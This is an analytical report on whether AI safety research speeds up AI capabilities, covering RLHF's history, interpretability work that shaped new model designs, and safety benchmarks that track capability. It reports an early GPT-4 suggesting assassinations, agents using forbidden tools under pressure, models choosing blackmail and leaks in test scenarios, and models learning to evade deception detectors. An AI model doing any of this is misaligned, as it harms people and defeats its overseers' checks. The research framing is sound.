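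Ball and Hackemann collect evidence that this is already happening. Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter out politically sensitive training material. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. Private owners can do similar things. Elon Musk said he would "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model Grok. Its tone then changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

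Research on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, could have a leakage ratio of zero and so pass every test in the previous section. Whether it did good would still depend on who wrote the restrictions, because the same defence might block a terrorist's requests in one country and a student's questions about Tiananmen Square in another.

These cases show that governments and companies use alignment methods for political control, but not how much safety research has added to what censors could already do. Keyword lists are crude, and a government can simply ban a model, an objection that Ball and Hackemann themselves discuss. Safety research probably contributes more through methods that train a model to follow written principles, because a developer can rewrite the principles without collecting new human ratings. In 2024 the Chinese regulator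 revealed plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi's political philosophy.

Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards also hurt people. They call for independent audits, tests that detect censorship, and enough competing models for users to switch.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the general difficulty the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI is aligned with. A user can be a bad principal too. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. In one sense, this early version was better aligned with its users than the version OpenAI released.

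### Judging one's own project

To apply any of these accounts, researchers have to predict what other people will do with work that may not exist yet, and the researchers usually want to go ahead with that work. One commenter on Soares's argument pointed out that most of the ways a project could help safety haven't happened yet, so a researcher can reach almost any conclusion about it. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that somebody who joins OpenAI to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to describe favourably to their acquaintances.

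The post argues that people with many ideas will do better because they can drop the bad ones. This is true if they can tell which ones are bad. Suppose the limit on the leakage ratio is 0.1 and a researcher has five ideas, each with a true ratio of 0.15, so none should go ahead. If each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true value, each idea has a 50% chance of being estimated at 0.075 and appearing to pass. The chance that at least one appears to pass is 97%, and the researcher will choose one that does. This happens even to an honest researcher, and wishful thinking makes it worse.

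Asking researchers to write down the risks hasn't helped much. Ball and Hackemann cite Ashurst and colleagues' analysis of the impact statements that researchers submitted in 2020 to NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Most wrote superficially about impacts and covered benefits more than harms.

Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and foundations consult outside experts before funding alignment work, and have people look systematically for ways it could backfire. An outside expert has less reason than the project's researchers to want it approved, but neither knows how much safety research remains. The expert can still compare the project with earlier safety techniques, whose effects on capabilities people have had time to observe.

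## Safety research that made AI systems more capable

RLHF is the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities, according to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that do both. Interpretability research and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, have also helped people build more capable systems. Whether this was a good trade depends on what safety research gained and how much the work sped up capabilities progress. Nobody has measured that speedup in any of the three cases.

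### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. If someone asks such a model a question, it may reply with five more questions, because an exam paper would continue that way. RLHF usually takes four steps to turn it into an assistant:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
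3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
4. The first model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model saves labour because people can compare thousands of answers but not millions. The procedure works the same way whatever people prefer, so the language model learns to refuse if they choose refusals over instructions for making anthrax, and learns to write better code if they choose code that works.

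Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was too expensive to be practical. He wanted to show that it worked so that researchers could move on to harder versions, such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers to help a person judge. He considered using simulated feedback in the first project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. A team at OpenAI completed the first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others there later turned the method into products.

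OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano wrote his defence soon after that release. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that OpenAI could have made a similar product by training a model to imitate good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily try it and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. His main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The critic thought that with imitation alone, it would have been much harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things.

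The best evidence either side had was a comparison between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. These results don't settle the dispute, because both models learned from human ratings. They show at most what reinforcement learning added, and OpenAI may also have changed the rest of the training data.

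A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in too many ways to show the commercial value of RLHF. It repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. It could also search the web, so users could plant pages there to provoke it.

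Both sides nevertheless tried to estimate how much sooner AGI might arrive. The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200–500 billion, and that this money was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as ordinary AI spending. Christiano accepted that investment might have risen by 2–5% but expected a smaller effect.

| What sped up AGI | Who estimated it | How much sooner |
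|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | His critic | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of that, if it was half | His critic | 4–8 weeks |

The critic put RLHF's share at half or more. All of these numbers are guesses, as both men said of their own, but they allow a rough version of the 1/f test. Suppose AGI was 20 years away when ChatGPT came out. Eight weeks is then about 0.8% of the remaining capability research, so RLHF passes if it accounted for more than 0.8% of the remaining safety research. With a few days instead of eight weeks, the threshold drops to about 0.05%.

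### What safety gained from RLHF

Christiano credits RLHF with several benefits. It solved basic problems, such as models ignoring what the user wanted, that he thought people had to solve before working on harder ones. It gave researchers practice in turning alignment theory into working systems. Later methods could also reuse parts of it, since debate, like RLHF, needs a reward learned from an expensive human judge.

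Christiano conceded that later methods, such as debate, took longer than he expected to give interesting results. He had thought a smaller version of GPT-3 would be enough, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else, waited for larger models, and used RLHF once somebody had built it for commercial reasons. Christiano found this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

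This argument assumes that somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thinks somebody obviously would have, and gives John Schulman as an example, whose team he believed had made ChatGPT. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and that the only other capability-focused developer to have set up RLHF by then was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. The critic therefore saw little evidence of anyone inventing it independently.

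The critic also saw a dilemma for Christiano. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right. If a product team would have built RLHF two years later, his group made chatbots both safer and more profitable two years sooner. The length of that delay affects both the harm and the benefit, so it can't be used to dismiss the harm while still counting the full benefit.

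Some critics deny that the benefit was real, arguing that RLHF teaches a model to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, which hides its remaining faults. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder methods. He considers it unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force anyone to find a deep solution. He seems right about commercial developers, who had customers waiting, but his answer doesn't help a safety researcher who can no longer tell from a model's behaviour whether it is aligned or has only learned what raters like.

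Christiano's last argument is that holding RLHF back would have caused a sudden jump later, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they realized how capable it was. He thinks effects like this cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. A commenter replied that it would be better if people then collectively decided not to rush, and neither of them supported their view with measurements.

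Developers still use RLHF, but as one method among several. In June 2026, NVIDIA released a large language model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), along with the reward model it had used for RLHF. It had also trained the language model with automatically checked rewards, for tasks such as code and reasoning, and transferred skills to it from more than ten specialised models. If early RLHF work taught developers how to run reinforcement learning on language models, it contributed more to capabilities than the 2023 estimates suggest, because those mainly counted ChatGPT and the investment that followed.

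### Induction heads and new model designs

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic worked out how small language models continue patterns from earlier in a text. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and use components called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" near the beginning and "Dr" appears again later, two heads in different layers can make the model predict "Okafor". The first head adds information about the previous token to each token. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed "Dr" last time and makes the model more likely to output it.

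*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that removing induction heads from a small model damages its ability to learn from text in the prompt. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complex.

Mckernon expected narrow findings about small networks to advance capabilities very little, but people designing new kinds of model used this finding before the end of 2022. They wanted to replace attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. With attention, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models avoid these comparisons by compressing the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, but they were worse at language, and nobody was sure why.

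In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two small tests connected to the Anthropic work. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2" and "c 4" and has to produce the right number when one of the letters appears again. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could pass both tests. One part of the layer keeps track of the last few tokens, another stores information for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying their outputs by other signals lets the layer compare tokens.

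They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | – |

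H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, so the tests had identified a real weakness. But the last column suggests a simpler remedy, which is to add two ordinary attention layers. Gated State Spaces scored barely above the 5% expected from random guessing on the induction test, yet with those two layers its perplexity was only 0.2 points higher than that of H3 with the same addition. Without attention, the difference was 3 points.

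Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (*Hyena Hierarchy*, 2023) extended the tests, which they call "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and used them to design Hyena, a more general version of H3. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. Gu and Dao (*Mamba*, 2023) also started from the induction test and another in which a model must copy some tokens and ignore others. They let the model's memory depend on its input, so that it could store a name and discard filler. Their design combined H3's structure with a standard part of the transformer.

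These designs influenced later work, though H3 itself was soon out of date. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, treats H3 as the last and most successful attempt to make such models respond to content with a fixed memory rule, before Mamba replaced that rule with one that depends on the input. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes the design behind Evo 2, a model descended from Hyena and trained on DNA. Researchers were still training similar billion-parameter models for *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026).

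Mamba's successors were later used in large commercial language models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 layers and layers of specialised subnetworks, with only a few attention layers. The largest, with 550 billion parameters, produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three competing open models at similar accuracy. The speedup can't be attributed to the Mamba layers alone, because NVIDIA also changed other parts of the design and ran its model on different software from the competitors'.

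It is even harder to say how much of this progress depended on Anthropic's work. Researchers already knew that state space models were worse at language, and they had used versions of associative recall for years before anyone described induction heads. Gu and Dao call their selection mechanism "quite natural" and mention earlier attempts at special cases. On the other hand, the induction test needed only a two-layer model and sequences of 30 tokens, whereas the comparison on web text required training each model on 50 billion tokens. Interpretability probably saved the designers some time, but no experiment shows whether it saved them weeks or years.

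Safety research gained a well-supported explanation of one mechanism and some evidence that people can understand parts of a language model. No one has shown that this made a deployed model safer. The results spread within months, although Gooen and Shovelain had hoped that safety results would spread slowly because capability researchers read a different literature.

### Training on what interpretability finds

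A developer could also use interpretability tools during training. The guess detector described earlier would supply a reward, which would make the model less likely to give answers that set it off. This could improve accuracy on questions that no human rater can judge, so the method is attractive for both safety and products.

The danger is that the model learns to evade the detector. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 and the detector flags 90 of them. After training, the detector flags only 5. The model may now make far fewer mistakes, or it may make as many as before but of a kind the detector can't recognise. The detector flags 5 answers in either case, so the developer needs an independent way to check the answers. A developer who already had one would have had less need for the detector.

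A commenter under Christiano's post made a related argument in 2023, comparing two models that give identical answers. A developer rewards the first for passing a truth detector, while the second learns to imitate the first model's answers. The commenter expected the first to score as more truthful on the detector, because training had optimised it to do so. Its internal workings would then interfere with attempts to understand it.

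This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often evasion happens or how strong it would be. Christiano had asked for direct empirical evidence of such risks. A developer could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking, but a model that learned to evade the first might also evade the second, particularly if the two detectors work in similar ways. If that happened, the developer would have a better product but would have lost a tool for detecting deception.

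### Tests that became training material

Evaluations can suffer in much the same way when developers train on them. NVIDIA provides a well-documented case. For its 2026 model, it took the practice questions that accompany many public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and generated large numbers of new ones with the same structure, subject, difficulty and answer format. It didn't use the questions reserved for testing. To see whether the new material helped, NVIDIA gave an existing model further training on 100 billion tokens:

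| Test | Score without the new questions | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Code, average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Commonsense | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

GPQA consists of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25. The model began only slightly above that, and some of its large gain may have come from learning to handle that kind of question. Its other scores rose by less than 2 points. NVIDIA did something similar for law. Additional training material, some of it modelled on particular kinds of legal question, raised a smaller model's average score on the benchmark LegalBench from 64.6 to 74.7.

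If the models really learned science and law, the benchmarks helped NVIDIA direct its capability research. If they mostly learned the test format, their scores now overstate what they can do. Either outcome is bad for safety researchers, because they have a more capable model to deal with or a less informative test.

The same collection of training data includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations. NVIDIA lists moral scenarios next to factual recall as a capability it wants to improve. Training on these questions may well make a model behave better, but the more closely they resemble a moral test, the less reliably a good score on that test predicts what the model will do elsewhere.

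These are tests of knowledge and judgement, and they don't show that anyone has trained a model on a test of dangerous abilities to make it more dangerous, though doing so would be technically easy. Testing whether a model can break into a computer requires a realistic task and an automatic way to check for success, as does reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's comparison also measures only what the extra questions added. Without any benchmarks, the company could have written science questions from textbooks, and nobody knows how much worse those questions would have been.

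### Safety methods that developers want anyway

Some people therefore see spillover as an advantage. Their argument starts from the alignment tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra money, time or computation needed to make an AI system aligned, or the performance lost in doing so. The best case under that definition is no tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes a better one, in which a safety method makes the system more capable, so developers adopt it without being persuaded or compelled.

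The proposal assumes that commercial pressure towards more powerful AI is too strong to stop. Under that pressure, developers have a reason to drop safety methods that reduce performance and adopt ones that improve it. Ideally, a method would eliminate the risk of extinction and be so useful that nobody could compete without it. RLHF is the main existing example of a safety method that improves performance. Its supporters point out that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the version trained only to predict text.

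The proposal also cites OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 that did four times as well on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. It attributes the improvement to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, although a commenter noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using that method. More speculatively, the proposal suggests designing an AI to care about other agents' goals, which might also make the AI better at predicting people. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* has since repeated the general argument to policymakers and investors. AE Studio has an interest in the conclusion because it works on alignment.

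Many alignment researchers seem open to work that advances both safety and capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred of them, in which about 70% disagreed with the statement that people should avoid alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities. But a commenter pointed out that "some probability" could mean one in a million, so even a very cautious researcher could disagree.

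The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 has a more serious problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Suppose a model that only predicts text completes 40 of 100 harmless tasks. After training to be helpful it completes 80, and after further training to refuse dangerous requests it completes 76, because it refuses a few harmless ones by mistake. The training overall improved performance by 36 tasks, but the part that prevents misuse reduced it by 4. A developer who cares only about performance will skip that part. The same applies to an AI agent that checks the likely consequences of its actions before it acts. Checking whether a plan will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether the plan is ethical takes slightly longer.

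Even a method with a truly negative tax may leave the larger problem unsolved. One commenter distinguished how much safety work reduces a system's usefulness on average from how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. Safety work can make systems more useful on average even if a safe transformative AI is much harder to build. In Gooen and Shovelain's terms, f could be 10 even if every safety method had a negative tax.

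The racing objection is that developers adopt these methods because they make AI more valuable, which attracts more investment. A critic of the proposal argued that all the cases made for RLHF so far show this effect, and that it makes the alignment problem worse until the problem is solved. The proposal's defenders replied that the world is already moving as fast as it can, and that they want developers to choose these methods over others that bring similar gains without the safety.

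So the argument depends on whether a safety method replaces another source of capability progress or adds to it. Suppose AGI is 10 years away, but the research needed to make it safe will take 12 years, and a new method shortens that research by 4 years. If developers use the method in place of something equally profitable, AGI still arrives in 10 years, and the safety research finishes 2 years before it. If they use it in addition to everything else and AGI arrives 3 years sooner, the safety research finishes a year after AGI arrives.

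Christiano's view of RLHF fits the first case, because he thought imitation would have worked nearly as well, while his critic's view fits the second. Developers have since tended to combine methods. NVIDIA, for example, used imitation, RLHF, automatically checked rewards and specialised teacher models in a single system. This favours the critic's view, but it doesn't show how much RLHF added to the other methods.

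## Testing whether safety scores only measure capability

To judge whether a safety method such as RLHF improved safety enough to justify what it added to capabilities, people need to measure safety separately. Developers usually do this with benchmarks. A new model often scores better than the last one, which may mean that it is safer or only that it is more capable. For instance, a larger model tends to repeat fewer common misconceptions even if nobody has done safety research on it.

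Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how many safety benchmarks are open to this confusion. Safetywashing means presenting capability progress as safety progress, intentionally or not. Ren and colleagues thought people could argue plausibly for or against counting almost any topic as safety research, so they looked for a test that didn't depend on such arguments.

### How the test works

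The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many language models on 12 capability benchmarks, in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Rescale each column to have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighting of the 12 columns that spreads the models out most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's weighted total is its capability score.
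3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher numbers for safer behaviour.
4. Rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate how well the rankings agree. This rank correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues did this for 26 chat models and, separately, for 27 base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results on the 12 benchmarks and 78.3% in the base models'. Models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others, so a single number summarizes each model's results fairly well.

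The last step is easy to do by hand. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 18 models, including the five below. I use GPQA, a science test, as the capability score. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent, a model that can act by using software tools, will carry out harmful tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which are unsafe. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 the lowest.

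| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | Rank difference, squared | R-Judge accuracy | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 (1) | 0.89 (5) | 16 | 0.52 (1) | 0 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 (2) | 0.24 (1) | 1 | 0.71 (2) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 (3) | 0.47 (2) | 1 | 0.77 (4) | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 (4) | 0.62 (3) | 1 | 0.78 (5) | 1 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 (5) | 0.77 (4) | 1 | 0.76 (3) | 4 |
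| Total | | | 20 | | 6 |

For n models without ties, the formula is:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × total / (n(n² − 1))

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. The correlation with GPQA is therefore 1 − 120/120 = 0 for AgentHarm and 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 for R-Judge.

AgentHarm scores may still be related to capability. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the other four models rank in the same order on both tests, and the correlation is 1. Llama's high safety score may also be misleading. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the tasks.

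### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and they call anything below 40% low.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
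| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

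"Safetywashing" concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlate closely with capability. MT-Bench, which it classes as a test of alignment with human preferences, correlated more strongly with the capability score than two capability tests usually do with each other. A developer could raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and call the result alignment progress.

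The negative correlations mean that more capable models scored worse on safety. For WMDP this is true almost by definition, because a model loses points for having hazardous knowledge. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because nothing in the test requires a capable model to flatter people.

The result can also depend on how researchers score a single property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One measure of this, calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. A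 model that always gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it answers more questions correctly.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful for testing a safety method if researchers compare the same model's results before and after applying the method. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that people will consistently use benchmarks this way. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

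They also suggest that safety researchers leave alone any problem that larger models will probably solve anyway. This is sensible if the trend continues, but the strongest models they list, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, are long out of date. The study covers question-answering chatbots from 2024, while newer tests are mostly of agents, which can do harm themselves.

### Capable agents are not reliably safer

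*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents will choose a harmful shortcut. In each of 5,874 simulated tasks, an agent has a safe tool, a forbidden tool, and a warning about the damage the forbidden one would cause. The safe tool always returns an error. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the agent, for example by announcing a closer deadline.

On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Pearson correlation (calculated from the scores themselves instead of ranks) between safety and general capability was only about 0.10.

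With so few models, a correlation of 0.10 is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The capability measure is also questionable. Sehwag and colleagues used a public ranking of chatbots based on which of two answers people prefer, and Ren and colleagues had classed the same ranking as a safety benchmark.

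The experiment is more convincing about single models. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's use of it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, though neither the warning nor the model's capability had changed. When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool. A test like ETHICS, which measures whether a model recognises wrongdoing, would not have detected the problem.

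Wang and colleagues' audit, from July 2026, gives a less stable picture. They measured capability by averaging results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and compared it with three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Correlation, original models | Correlation, with newly added models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.45 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
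| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original models, the more capable ones seemed more willing to blackmail people or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and safety scores was −0.44 before the researchers rescaled the capability scores. It was 0.07 among the 19 models added later and −0.16 across all 40. The interval around −0.16 still includes −0.44, so the data can't show whether the relationship weakened.

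The differences between individual models are much clearer. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

### Safety tests that disagree with each other

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of safety test changes which models look safe. R-Judge's official score has a further flaw, which is that it rewards always answering "unsafe". It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

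Small samples also misled the researchers for a while. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge appeared to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and analysed the 48 left after dropping those with unreliable or nearly uniform results. Capability tests agreed with each other fairly consistently. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often didn't agree even with other tests of the same thing, and some correlations were negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude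 that the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours.

Their results partly support Ren and colleagues. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

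They also found that among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. This may explain some of the high correlations from 2024, since most of Ren and colleagues' 12 capability tests are multiple choice, and so is the version of TruthfulQA they used.

### Correlation, effect and leakage

A high correlation between capability and safety scores across models does not establish that capability makes models safer. Nor does it establish the separate claim that safety research advances capabilities.

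Suppose a careful developer releases models with capability scores of 70, 80 and 90 and safety scores of 90, 88 and 86. A careless one releases models with capability scores of 40, 50 and 60 and safety scores of 60, 58 and 56. Across all six models, the rank correlation between capability and safety is 0.54. Yet each developer's models become less safe as they become more capable. The correlation is positive only because the careful developer's models are also more capable.

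Something like this could easily affect the real data. When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the correlations between safety and capability scores differed in sign, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

To find the effect of capability on safety, researchers have to change a model's capability and test its safety again. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They gave small models extra training on specific tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on school mathematics, Qwen-4B's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, and its harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Llama-8B's accuracy also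 rose, from 45.9% to 68.5%, but its harmful answers increased from 5.1% to 6.9%.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on the test. Llama-8B looked safer than before on one set of questions and less safe on another. After Qwen-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, its rate of harmful answers apparently jumped to 48.7%. It had started answering many safety questions with a single letter, and the AI judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

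Leakage is also different, because it depends on what a research project releases to others. Suppose a safety team publishes a method that raises every developer's capability score by five points. The project has leaked a great deal, but the rank correlation doesn't change because every model keeps its place in the ranking. None of these studies can therefore estimate the leakage ratio, α.

Studies of safety scores also can't estimate β, the safety progress that results from a unit of capability progress. A stronger model might be more sycophantic but help researchers discover how to detect deception. That discovery would count towards β, but a study of safety scores would record only the sycophancy.

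### An experiment that could measure leakage

An experiment to estimate α would compare teams of researchers instead of finished models. Suppose 30 teams start with the same model and the same budget, and 15 chosen at random receive a set of unpublished safety results. Each team tries to reach a fixed level of capability as cheaply as possible while making its model safe. Outsiders then evaluate all the models at that level with safety tests the teams haven't seen.

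If the teams with the results need 6% less computation and their serious failures fall from 10% to 7%, the results save 2% of computation for each percentage point reduction in failures. A set of jailbreak defences that saved 1% and reduced failures by 4 points would save only an eighth as much computation per point. The comparison also accounts for methods that developers would have found anyway, because the other 15 teams are free to invent them. Christiano and his critic could only guess at this effect for RLHF.

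A similar experiment could estimate β by giving some safety teams early access to a stronger model and comparing their discoveries with those of teams that have only the old one.

Neither experiment would measure how much research remains, so comparing the resulting α with 1/f would require a separate estimate of f. Both would also miss slow effects. Model designs that drew on induction heads research took about three years to reach large commercial models, and few developers would keep a useful safety result from half their teams for that long.

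## How much capability progress helps safety research

In the condition for safety research to finish first, s(1 − fα) > fg, outside capability research appears only as a threat. Gooen and Shovelain's model has no term for the safety progress that results from a unit of capability progress. The extension below, which is original to this report, adds one, called β.

### Adding β to the condition

With the new term, safety research advances by s + βg units a year, while capability research still advances by g + αs. Safety research finishes first when F / (s + βg) is less than G / (g + αs), which rearranges to:

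s(1 − fα) > g(f − β)

Safety researchers now have to produce only f − β units, instead of f, for each unit of outside capability research, in addition to offsetting their own leakage.

The programme that produced 180 units of safety research a year finished 0.6 years late. That case required 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capability research, with f at 10, α at 0.05 and g at 10. If β is 2, outside capability research adds 20 units of safety progress a year. Safety research then takes 10.0 years and AGI becomes possible after 10.5, so the programme succeeds.

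It doesn't follow that more capability research would help further. If g doubles to 20, safety research finishes sooner, after 9.1 years, but AGI becomes possible after 6.9. Even raising g from 10 to 11.5 makes the programme fail. The faster outsiders work, the larger β has to be for the same 180 units to be enough:

| Outside capability research each year | β must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 5.5 |
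| 50 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 9.1 |

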